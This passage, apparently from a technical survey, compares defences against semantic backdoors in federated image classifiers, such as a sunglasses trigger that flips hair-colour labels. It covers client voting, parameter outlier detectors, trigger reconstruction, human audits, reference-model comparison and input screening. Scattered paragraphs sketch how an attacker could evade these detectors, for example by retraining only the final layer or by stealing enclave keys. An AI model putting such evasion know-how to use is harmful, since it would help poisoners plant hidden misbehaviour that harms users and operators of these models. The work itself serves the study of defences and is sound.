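Suppose the inspecting client's own training moved a layer's output by 0.20, another honest client's by 0.22 and an attacker's by 0.30. The ratios to the inspecting client's distance are 1.1 and 1.5, and the scores are 0.01 and 0.25. The attacker's distance is only about 1.4 times the other honest client's, but its score is 25 times as high.

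Malicious clients can feed false images to their enclaves, so the server cannot trust every vote. Under a simple majority vote with nine malicious clients out of 20, one mistake by an honest client could produce a 10–10 tie and let a poisoned model through. CrowdGuard instead sorts the complete ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. This method still requires a majority of clients to be honest.

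The standard test for CrowdGuard used a semantic trigger, again cars in front of striped walls, with nine of 20 clients malicious. CrowdGuard caught all nine and flagged no honest client. The result was the same with pixel patterns, with other amounts of poisoned data, with 100 clients of whom 49 were malicious, and with many ways of dividing the data among clients. The only failure came in the first round, when the global model was still random and CrowdGuard could not tell honest models from malicious ones. The attack also failed to implant the backdoor in that round.

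### Detectors that never run an image

Some systems with similar aims examine only the parameters. ARIBA, the detector of Mi and colleagues, is the one tried on a semantic trigger. It takes the changes each client made to one convolutional layer and treats each of the layer's small filters as a separate data point $x$. With $\bar{x}$ as the average and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of all the points, each point's distance from the average is

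$$d = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

ARIBA's distance measure scales each direction by its ordinary variation, as whitening does in SPECTRE. ARIBA marks the most distant filters as outliers and removes the clients that have the most outliers.

With green cars as the trigger, ARIBA removed all five attackers among 50 clients. It was set to remove ten clients, so it also removed five honest ones, and with no attack it would have removed ten honest ones. The attackers also multiplied their updates by ten, which made them easier to detect. When they used much smaller factors, ARIBA missed some of them, but the backdoor then rarely worked.

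*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes FedMAST, whose "features" are 22 statistics of each parameter update, such as its length and the share of the change in the last layer. FedMAST uses no probe set. It checks each client's statistics against the other clients' and against accepted updates from earlier rounds, and also checks pairs of statistics in which suppressing one tends to disturb the other. It normally rejects clients that fail at least two of these three checks, and separately tracks slow drift in each client's updates. FedMAST let through at most 7.7% of malicious updates in six attacks, but none of the reported tests used a semantic trigger.

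The table gives the detection results, using a semantic trigger wherever the researchers tested one.

| Detector | What it examines | Trigger | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGuard | Every layer, on clients' images | Semantic: cars by striped walls | 100% | 0% |
| ARIBA | Parameters of one layer | Semantic: green cars | 100% | 11% |
| BackdoorIndicator | Outputs on 800 unrelated images | Semantic: cars by striped walls | 17–91% | 20–38% |
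| DeepSight | Outputs and last-layer changes | Semantic: cars by striped walls | 1–8% | 4–12% |
| FeRA | Last hidden layer, on 64 images | Artificial (Neurotoxin attack) | 94–100% | 16–36% |
| FedMAST | Parameter updates | No semantic trigger reported | 92–100% | 4–24% |

The rows do not rank the detectors, because the federations differ. CrowdGuard and ARIBA were tested against several attackers with the same backdoor, mostly in a single round, while DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator were tested against one attacker for 250 rounds. Li and Dai's comparison omits CrowdGuard and ARIBA but includes FLAME, which caught at most 4% of the striped-wall updates and rejected about 44% of honest ones. None of the six detectors has a published result on the sunglasses backdoor.

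### Probes without sunglasses

A backdoored model behaves most differently when the trigger is present, but a small probe set may not contain it. If a share $p$ of ordinary images shows the trigger, a random probe set of $n$ images has none with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of ordinary images show people in sunglasses, a random set of 64 images, the size FeRA uses, has a 53% chance of containing none. That chance falls to 37% with 100 images and 5% with 300. If the trigger appears in one image in 1,000, the server needs about 3,000 probe images to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. For a blue cap above a stop sign, no realistic number of random photographs would be enough.

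A single triggered probe is also weak evidence. The person in it must not already have black hair, and even then a prediction of "black hair" looks like an ordinary mistake. If 1% of people wear sunglasses and 30% have black hair, the server needs about 1,300 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least five people who wear sunglasses and don't have black hair. Someone would still have to notice that the mislabelled people all wear sunglasses.

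Whether a triggered probe helps also depends on the statistic. Suppose a client's training leaves 63 of FeRA's 64 probes in place and moves the one with sunglasses by a distance $D$. Then $\sigma_i = D^2/64$, so the variance grows with the movement. FeRA's main rule flags low variance, so this probe would make the attacker look more honest. CrowdGuard's squared score rises, as it should. If a class has 256 images and one triggered image has a ratio of 10, that image alone adds $81/256 \approx 0.32$ to the class average, compared with the honest model's 0.01 in the earlier example.

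CrowdGuard also has far more probes, since each client in its tests held 2,560 images. Voting loses some of this advantage when the trigger is rare. If one image in 10,000 contains the trigger, a client with 2,560 images has a 77% chance of holding no triggered image. The chance that all 11 honest clients lack one is only 6%, but if only one client detects the backdoor, the others would outvote it.

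### Whether the backdoor shows without its trigger

These detectors therefore depend mainly on backdoored models also behaving differently on ordinary images. The CrowdGuard experiments are good evidence that they often do. CIFAR-10 contains only 12 known cars in front of striped walls, so few honest clients could have had one. In the standard test the clients' classes barely overlapped, and most honest clients apparently had no photographs of cars, but the honest clients still identified the malicious models.

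FeRA's results are consistent with this. The Neurotoxin attack succeeded 3.6% of the time when the server's 64 probes were photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes from the task's data, and 1.4% of the time when the probes came from the task's own data.

Backdoored models seem to differ from clean ones more clearly in their hidden representations than in their outputs. Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFle, in which clients check the new global model's errors on their own data. BaFFle let through a backdoor that worked 80% of the time, while CrowdGuard detected every malicious model in the same setting.

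It is less certain that the detectors are reacting to the backdoor itself. The attackers in the CrowdGuard tests used a modified training objective as well as wrong labels, and either could change the hidden layers. A useful control would be a client that trains with the attacker's objective on correctly labelled photographs. If CrowdGuard flagged that client too, an attacker who used a more ordinary objective might escape detection.

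#### The claim that no attacker can hide in every layer

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot disguise a backdoor in all hidden layers without weakening it, which is one reason CrowdGuard inspects every layer. The argument is plausible if the layers are compared on all possible inputs, since a network that computes the same things as a clean one on every input has no backdoor. But a detector compares them only on its probe inputs. In the toy hair-colour network, an attacker could add a sunglasses feature that is exactly zero for every face without sunglasses. All layers would then behave normally on every probe without sunglasses, and the backdoor would still work at full strength.

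An attacker might not need to change the hidden layers. If the global model's features already distinguish sunglasses, the attacker can retrain only the final layer to count sunglasses as evidence of black hair. The hidden features would then match the global model's on every image, with or without the trigger. FeRA would give this client its most suspicious variance score, but the client's parameters would align closely with the global model's, so the three-part rule would probably not flag it. CrowdGuard also compares the final outputs, but the attacker could keep those outputs close to normal on probes without sunglasses.

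The claim therefore describes what training usually does, and it needs testing against attackers who try to violate it. Rieger and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, and CrowdGuard detected both. One kept the parameters close to the global model's, and the other imitated a benign model's layer outputs on the attacker's own data. The researchers explain that the attacker cannot see the images other clients will use to inspect its model, and that stronger disguises stopped the backdoor from working. Like the first attack, SABLE keeps the malicious model's parameters close to the global model's, but it adds the separation penalty.

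Inspecting more layers does not help every detector. The Neurotoxin attack succeeded 1.4% of the time when FeRA used features from the last hidden layer and 10.6% when it used features from a middle layer. When Obioma and colleagues joined early, middle and late features into one list, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. They suggest that ordinary variation in the extra features hid the signal. CrowdGuard may avoid this problem because it reduces each layer's features to a distance before combining layers.

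### Honest clients with unusual data

An honest client, such as a ski club whose photographs nearly all show people in sunglasses, would return an unusual model. Rejecting that model would also discard the contribution of correctly labelled photographs that help to weaken the backdoor.

An average false alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread across honest clients. In one FedMAST experiment with uneven data ($\alpha = 0.3$), the system rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the other honest clients 19% of the time. A client in that federation sends an update in about 20 of the 200 rounds, so the system would accept only three or four updates from each of the five, and about 16 from each of the others.

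The mix of labels does not explain why FedMAST rejected these clients. The most common class made up 43% of their images, compared with 46% across all clients. The global model's accuracy hardly changed, from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end, so monitoring overall accuracy alone would give little reason to investigate. Subramanian and colleagues do not report how well the model worked on the rejected clients' images. They suggest calibrating the thresholds for each client.

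DeepSight assumes that honest clients hold varied data. Rieger and colleagues, some of whom had also developed DeepSight, point out that this assumption fails when honest clients hold images from only one class. In a test with ten clients, each holding a different class, CrowdGuard caught the four attackers and accepted the six honest clients. It also raised no false alarm in a test without attackers in which 40% of the clients shared the same main class. These tests divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly by class, but real clients also differ in cameras, lighting and image quality.

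CrowdGuard's perfect record is a little surprising, because it applies three of its statistical tests, each at a 1% significance level, to two kinds of distance. Even in a round without attackers, those six tests could give an honest client a false alarm up to 6% of the time, and the outlier rules could add more. Voting should correct these errors when clients make them independently, but not when the same honest model looks unusual to every client.

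Using evidence from several rounds may help. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector that examines parameters. It finds the layers in which clients' updates differ most, groups clients by those layers, and then uses scores accumulated over earlier rounds to clear honest clients placed in the suspect group. For confirmed suspects, it replaces only those layers with the same layers from a similar trusted client. Its false alarm rate stayed below 10%, compared with 31% to 32% for the closest defence of similar effectiveness. The triggers were artificial patterns, and a patient attacker could try to build up good scores before attacking.

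False alarms matter even more when attackers are rare. At BackdoorIndicator's average rates, a round with one attacker among ten clients produces about 0.7 correct flags and 2.2 false ones. A round with one attacker among 1,000 clients would produce about 240 false flags. A server could reasonably give a flagged client less weight for that round, as FeRA does, but would have little basis for expelling or accusing it.

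### The conflict with secure aggregation

All these detectors need to examine individual models, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. FedMAST also needs a stable pseudonym for each client to track the client's updates over time. Obioma and colleagues suggest that the server could extract FeRA's features inside protected hardware, but they did not build this.

CrowdGuard uses protected hardware on both the server and the clients. The server's enclave receives the clients' encrypted models, collects the votes and releases only the average of the accepted models, so the server's operator never sees an individual update. Before sending anything, each side checks which program the other's enclave is running. This design replaces secure aggregation's cryptographic guarantee with trust in the hardware.

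The overhead rises quickly with the number of clients. Inspecting 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds per client inside an enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor outside one. Communication is a greater difficulty, because each client must receive every other client's model. Twenty clients need 380 transfers per round, and 100 clients need 9,900. The server could choose a random subset of clients as inspectors, but the inspectors might then lack an honest majority even if most clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues calculate that this risk is negligible with 50 inspectors out of 1,000, provided that the share of malicious clients is small.

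Sending every client's model to every client's machine also gives a dishonest client a chance to steal the other models. Rieger and colleagues note that known attacks on enclaves leak less than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, copying a standard ResNet-18 (about 45 megabytes) would take more than five days. But the attacker could steal the enclave's encryption key instead. A 32-byte key would take less than a second, and with the right key the attacker could read the models in transit or impersonate an enclave. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but assume that the hardware is secure.

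## Auditing the finished model and screening its inputs

Anyone with the finished model can measure its accuracy separately on genuine photographs that share an attribute, such as sunglasses, a hat or a beard. Only the attacker knows the trigger, but a defender might guess it if it occurs in ordinary photographs. The check needs only the global model and some labelled photographs, so it also works under secure aggregation.

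### Accuracy by attribute

Suppose 2% of test photographs show someone in sunglasses, 75% of those people do not have black hair, and the backdoor succeeds 85% of the time, roughly SABLE's rate against several defences. Then

$$\text{loss of overall accuracy} \le 0.02 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 \approx 1.3\%$$

$$\text{accuracy on sunglasses wearers} \le 1 - 0.75 \times 0.85 \approx 36\%$$

The loss could be smaller than 1.3 points because a clean model would already misclassify some of these people. The accuracy on wearers could be lower than 36% because the backdoored model also makes ordinary mistakes. A loss of 1.3 points is within the normal variation between training runs, and in the SABLE tests some attacked models were more accurate than models trained without attackers. An accuracy of 36% on one recognisable group is much easier to notice.

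The check does not need many photographs. A test set of 1,000 would include about 20 people in sunglasses. If a clean model is 86% accurate on them, it makes eight or more mistakes only 0.4% of the time, while the backdoored model does so about 99% of the time. Even if the backdoor succeeds only 60% of the time, as it did under FLAME on one network, the backdoored model still makes that many mistakes about 75% of the time. A defender who tests 23 attributes this way would wrongly flag at least one of them in about 8% of clean models, but could repeat the test on new photographs. The wrong labels are also a clue, because the backdoored model labels about 13 of the 15 or so wearers without black hair as "black hair", whereas ordinary mistakes should be more spread out.

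All this works only if the defender thinks of the right attribute and has test photographs that show it and are tagged for it. If one person in 1,000 wears the object, the defender needs about 20,000 photographs to include 20 wearers. If the attacker trained on edited photographs, the test can reveal the backdoor only if it also responds to the real object, as it did in the tests by Wenger and colleagues.

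An auditor could get around the shortage of tagged photographs by copying the attacker's method. The auditor would take, say, 200 portraits that the model correctly classifies as something other than black-haired, add sunglasses with an image editor, and count how many labels change to "black hair". As a control, the auditor would add a harmless object, such as a necklace. If the necklace also changes the labels, the model is probably reacting to traces of editing rather than to the sunglasses. Software could repeat this test for hundreds of objects, including some that never appear in the test set, but it could find the trigger only if that object were among those tried.

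A high count would not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models may make the same mistake. The auditor therefore needs a rough estimate of how often clean models make it. Whether a backdoor caused the mistake makes little difference to a user who gets the wrong answer.

### Clients who compare error rates

Clients can look for changes in the model's mistakes without guessing an attribute. BaFFLe, which Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BaFFLe*, asks clients to check each new global model on their private data:

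1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new model and the last 21 accepted ones.
2. For each class $y$, each client measures how often the model misclassifies members of $y$ and how often it wrongly assigns other images to $y$.
3. The client calculates how much each error rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per step.
4. It compares the newest set of changes with earlier ones using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If the newest point is more isolated than recent accepted ones were on average, the client votes to reject the model.
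5. The server discards the model if enough clients, five by default, vote against it.

Suppose the share of non-bird images that a client's model mislabels as birds usually changes by less than one percentage point per round. If it rose from 3% to 9% in one round, the client would probably vote against the new model.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with the 2018 semantic trigger, cars in front of striped walls. None of the clients that checked the model had a triggered image, so BaFFLe does not strictly need one, although some descriptions suggest it does. With the default settings, the clients' votes caught every poisoned model and rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. When the server checked alone, it also caught every poisoned model but rejected 11% to 19% of clean ones.

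The researchers also tested an attacker that adjusted its update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The server and clients together still caught every attempt, but the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three settings. The reported rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each is probably based on only nine attempts.

In these attacks, a single client multiplied its update to replace the global model in one round, causing the kind of abrupt jump that BaFFLe is designed to detect. The SABLE clients took part in every round and kept their models close to the global one, so the error rates might drift too slowly for the change in any one round to stand out. When the CrowdGuard researchers retested BaFFLe, it let through a backdoor that worked 80% of the time, which is another reason for caution.

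#### An earlier thesis on the same idea

The approach grew out of work that Möllering, in *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, carried out in 2019. One of the thesis's measures adds up the differences between the classes' error rates:

$$\sum_{y \neq y'} \lvert e(y) - e(y') \rvert$$

Here $e(y)$ is the rate at which the model wrongly assigns images to class $y$. A backdoor tends to raise this rate for its target class, which increases the sum. The server rejects a model if the sum is more than three standard deviations from the average of the last ten rounds.

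A malicious client attacked in every tenth round, using green cars, racing stripes or striped walls as the trigger. The server's check caught 87% of poisoned rounds but also rejected 15% of clean ones. A similar measure caught 77% of poisoned rounds and rejected 9% of clean ones. These two measures kept the backdoor from working in 13 of 18 runs. When clients did the checking, the best version caught 80% of poisoned rounds and rejected 8% of clean ones.

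The attack schedule suited the detector because nine clean rounds separated each attack from the next. If malicious clients take part in every round, as in the sunglasses federation, the ten rounds used for comparison are also poisoned. Möllering lists other attack intervals as future work.

In the thesis, Möllering also tested a form of activation clustering that a server could run because it uses test images instead of training images. The method assumes that a few triggered images occur naturally in the server's test set. On five clean and five poisoned models, a cutoff that flagged four poisoned models also flagged four clean ones. Möllering found this surprising because similar clustering had worked on artificial triggers.

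The small number of triggered images is a likely reason. The thesis lists only 12 photographs of cars by striped walls, while about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show birds, the target class. In poisoned models, the smaller cluster held 19% of the images on average, far more than 12 photographs could account for. K-means probably split the bird images by some ordinary difference, so the result is weak evidence about whether the triggered images had distinctive features.

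### Reconstructing the trigger

Another kind of audit tries to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural Cleanse*, does this by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any image. The auditor needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no triggered ones. For each label $t$, the search adjusts a pattern $P$ and a mask $M$, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

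$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M \cdot P$$

$$\min_{P,\,M}\; \text{loss}\big(t, f(x')\big) + \alpha \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The first term of the second formula is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images $x'$ to label $t$. The second term is small when the mask covers few pixels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The auditor repeats the search for every label and looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small.

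The method looks for small patterns because of how a backdoor works. Turning every image into a convincing member of some class normally takes a large change, but a backdoor offers a shortcut. If $\delta_t$ is the smallest change that sends all images to label $t$, it can be no larger than the trigger $T$. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image. The second is an assumption, based on the idea that an attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid attention.

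Sunglasses attract little attention, even though they cover many pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel portrait has about 50,000 pixels, so sunglasses that cover 5% of it take up about 2,500. Suppose the smallest patterns the search finds for blond, brown and grey hair cover 2,400, 2,600 and 2,900 pixels. A backdoor triggered by a 100-pixel patch would stand out, but one triggered by the sunglasses would not. The search might find a smaller substitute, such as a dark bar across the eyes, but like FilterFL it uses one fixed pattern for every image. Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged only one in ten models with a sunglasses backdoor.

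#### K-Arm and natural features

A backdoor may affect only one class, for example by making the model classify grey hair as black without affecting blond hair. An auditor then has to test every pair of classes. With $N$ classes, the auditor runs $N$ searches for general backdoors and $N(N-1)$ for specific pairs. The total is $N^2$, which is 16 for four hair colours and 10,000 for 100 classes.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, reduce this work by treating each search as an arm of a slot machine. Their program briefly runs every search that passes a preliminary screening, then spends most of its time on those where the pattern is shrinking fastest. It sometimes returns to the others, so it can still find a target class whose pattern was large at first. On more than 4,000 models from TrojAI, a US government competition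 in backdoor detection, it was 31 percentage points more accurate than Neural Cleanse.

K-Arm also tries to distinguish backdoors from natural features. A clean model may classify a cat as a dog if a dog's nose is pasted onto it. Shen and colleagues observe that such confusion usually works in both directions because the two classes are alike, whereas a backdoor shifts predictions only towards its target class. K-Arm therefore also runs the search in reverse, and does not treat a small pattern as a backdoor if an equally small one turns the target class back into the other class.

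This symmetry test could be useful for the sunglasses trigger, which makes the model label grey hair as black but not black hair as grey. The test would first need a search that can find the sunglasses, but Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude large triggers.

### People who judge models instead of images

People can help audit a model even if they cannot recognise a poisoned photograph. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked 15 people to decide whether image classifiers contained backdoors. The participants had a computer science background and knew the basics of machine learning, but were not familiar with backdoor attacks.

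The method generates images that show what pushes a model towards a wrong answer. Changing an image to mislead an ordinary network usually produces meaningless noise, so Sun and colleagues first make the classifier steadier. They add random noise to each input, remove it with a second network, and take the most common answer over many repetitions. They then change the image strongly enough to mislead this steadier classifier. If the model has a backdoor, patches of colour related to the trigger often appear. A person pastes a suspicious patch, or a colour picked from it, onto other images. If those images all switch to the same label, the model is probably poisoned.

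Each participant saw ten examples with the answers and then judged 50 models. Five participants worked with images from the steadier classifier, five with images from the original one, and five with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect the model's output.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Altered images, steadier classifier | 89% |
| Altered images, original classifier | 68% |
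| Saliency maps of ordinary images | 52% |

Unlike the saliency group, the two groups with altered images could also test their own triggers, so the fairer comparison is between 89% and 68%. The best group's triggers worked 97% of the time on poisoned models, while triggers made by the same procedure on clean models worked 6% of the time. With only five people per group, the percentages are rough.

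Human inspection is more practical here than for training images, because a person has to examine only one model instead of thousands of photographs, and nobody has to hand over private data. But all the triggers in the study were patches, and Sun and colleagues say their method does not directly apply to other kinds. They also built a black-and-white trigger to match the colours of the pandas in their images. It left no obvious coloured region, although patches cut from the altered images still worked at least 83% of the time. Sunglasses could be similarly hard to see among the dark eyes and shadows of a face, or they could appear as unmistakable dark ovals. Running the study on SABLE's models would settle the question.

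### Comparing a model with clean and poisoned references

In Berta and colleagues' audit for semantic backdoors, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from the training company, which is known as mystery shopping. For comparison, the authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models. The clean models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training images. For each poisoned model, unrelated images are added to one class of the training data, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse".

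To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and looks at the scores they give each class. If the two lists of scores for an image are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert\,\lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

For three classes, score lists of (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) have distance 0, because only the proportions matter. Lists of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) have distance 0.4. The standard deviation of these distances over all the images serves as the distance $d$ between the models. It is large when two models agree on most images but differ sharply on some. The suspect model $\theta$ then receives the score

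$$s(\theta) = \text{median of } d(\theta, \theta_i) \text{ over the clean reference models } \theta_i$$

The authority calls the model poisoned if its score exceeds a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of poisoned models caught} + \text{share of clean models accepted} - 1$$

Guessing gives a J of about 0, and perfect separation gives 1. With 14 models of each kind, a J of 0.86 means 26 of 28 correct answers, and 0.36 means 19.

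Berta and colleagues tested each model in turn against the other 27. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with both ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to mislead the model. For the results in the table, these changes altered each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
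|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distance on test photographs | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Model distance on generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP, best result | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Berta and colleagues used ModelDiff, an existing measure of similarity between models, within their own framework. Its good results suggest that much of the advantage comes from having reference models. K-Arm has no reference models and looks for small patterns that these backdoors don't have. Even a perfect score on 28 models leaves some uncertainty, since the 95% interval for J extends down to 0.80.

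#### Generated images and a provider that adapts

A provider that knows the method can try to make a poisoned model behave like a clean one. In one test, the provider trained a clean model, then trained a poisoned copy to give nearly the same scores on ordinary images. This made comparing the models on test photographs less effective.

Generated images worked better. For each class, the authority searches for a feature vector that the suspect model confidently assigns to the class but that points in a different direction from the feature vector of a real image of that class. It then generates an image with those features. For a model with the fruit backdoor, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit, which would also be a strong clue for a person.

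On a mixed set of ordinary and adaptive attacks, generated images gave a J of 0.72 (86% correct answers), compared with 0.48 for test photographs. The 0.72 result used 180 reference models, but using only 28 still gave 0.68. K-Arm scored 0 on the same set.

#### Why this may not find sunglasses

The backdoor inputs in these tests came from outside the task's data. Berta and colleagues noticed that poisoned models often assigned unfamiliar images in general to the poisoned class, not just those in the backdoor. A model trained to classify fruit as "horse" may also give that label to anything that isn't in one of the other classes. This side effect probably makes poisoned models easier to recognise. Portraits of people in sunglasses are familiar inputs for a hair-colour model, so there is no obvious reason why SABLE would cause this side effect.

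Generated images may have a similar problem, because they depend on finding features that lead to the target label but differ from those of genuine members of that class. If SABLE does move triggered portraits among those of black-haired people in feature space, there may be no such features to find.

The test closest to the sunglasses case used a model that recognised 100 people's faces, with photographs of another person added under one of the 100 names. The best J was 0.71 on training photographs but only 0.07 on generated images. This fits the idea that backdoors are harder to find when the triggered images resemble the ordinary data. But the models in this test had far more classes and no adversarial training, and either difference could also explain the result.

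A larger obstacle in a federation is that the method requires the clean training data and the training recipe. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out services that rely on a provider's private data. An auditor could train reference models on public portraits, but the federation's model would then differ from them because it was trained on different data, whether or not it had a backdoor. Training for fewer rounds than agreed can also cause a false alarm. Training the reference models takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse them as long as its test task stays secret.

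Another difference is that mystery shopping can catch a company that poisons the models it sells, while in the sunglasses attack the dishonest party is a client, and the company running the server may be honest.

### Screening live inputs

Once the model is in use, the deployer can examine each incoming photograph for signs of a trigger. STRIP, one of the defences that Wenger and colleagues tested, relies on a trigger dominating the model's answer even when other content changes. The deployer blends the photograph with several random clean ones and records the predicted labels. If $p_c$ is the share of blends that receive label $c$, the spread of the answers is their entropy:

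$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose the deployer makes ten blends. If the model labels four black, three brown, two blond and one grey, the entropy of the labels is about 1.85 bits. If it labels all ten black, the entropy is 0, which suggests that something in the photograph is overriding the rest of the blend. The deployer flags photographs whose entropy is below a cutoff, set so that only a small share of clean photographs are flagged.

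SCALE-UP, as Berta and colleagues describe it, multiplies a photograph's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, because predictions for triggered images tend to be less sensitive to this change. It needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor had no triggered inputs, so the results in the table are for a modified version that combines the scores of many images to judge the model. They are therefore weak evidence about how well SCALE-UP screens individual photographs.

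The colour of the sunglasses could affect both methods. Multiplying the pixel values turns bright skin white but leaves very dark areas dark, so black sunglasses would stay visible while white ones would fade into the face. But black hair also stays dark, so genuine black-haired people might also get stable predictions and cause false alarms.

#### How many alarms are real

For sunglasses, Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to flag 5% of clean inputs, and it caught 41% of triggered ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, which might be realistic if the trigger is a hat that only the attacker owns. Among 10,000 inputs, STRIP then raises an average of 0.41 correct alarms and about 500 false ones:

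$$\frac{0.41 \times 1}{0.41 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.08\%$$

Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real, so a reviewer would have to look at about 1,200 flagged photographs for each attack found. STRIP would also miss more than half of the attacks. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, STRIP could flag only about one clean input in 24,000. Automatically refusing every flagged input, without review, would turn away one honest user in 20.

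STRIP is more useful when the trigger is common. If 2% of ordinary inputs show people in sunglasses, 10,000 inputs include 200 of them, whether or not those people intend an attack. At the same rates, STRIP flags 82 of these photographs and 490 others. A reviewer who looked at 100 flagged photographs would therefore see about 14 people in sunglasses, compared with two in a random sample. This difference would give the defender an attribute to test, but it would not prove that the model has a backdoor, since sunglasses might disturb a clean model too.
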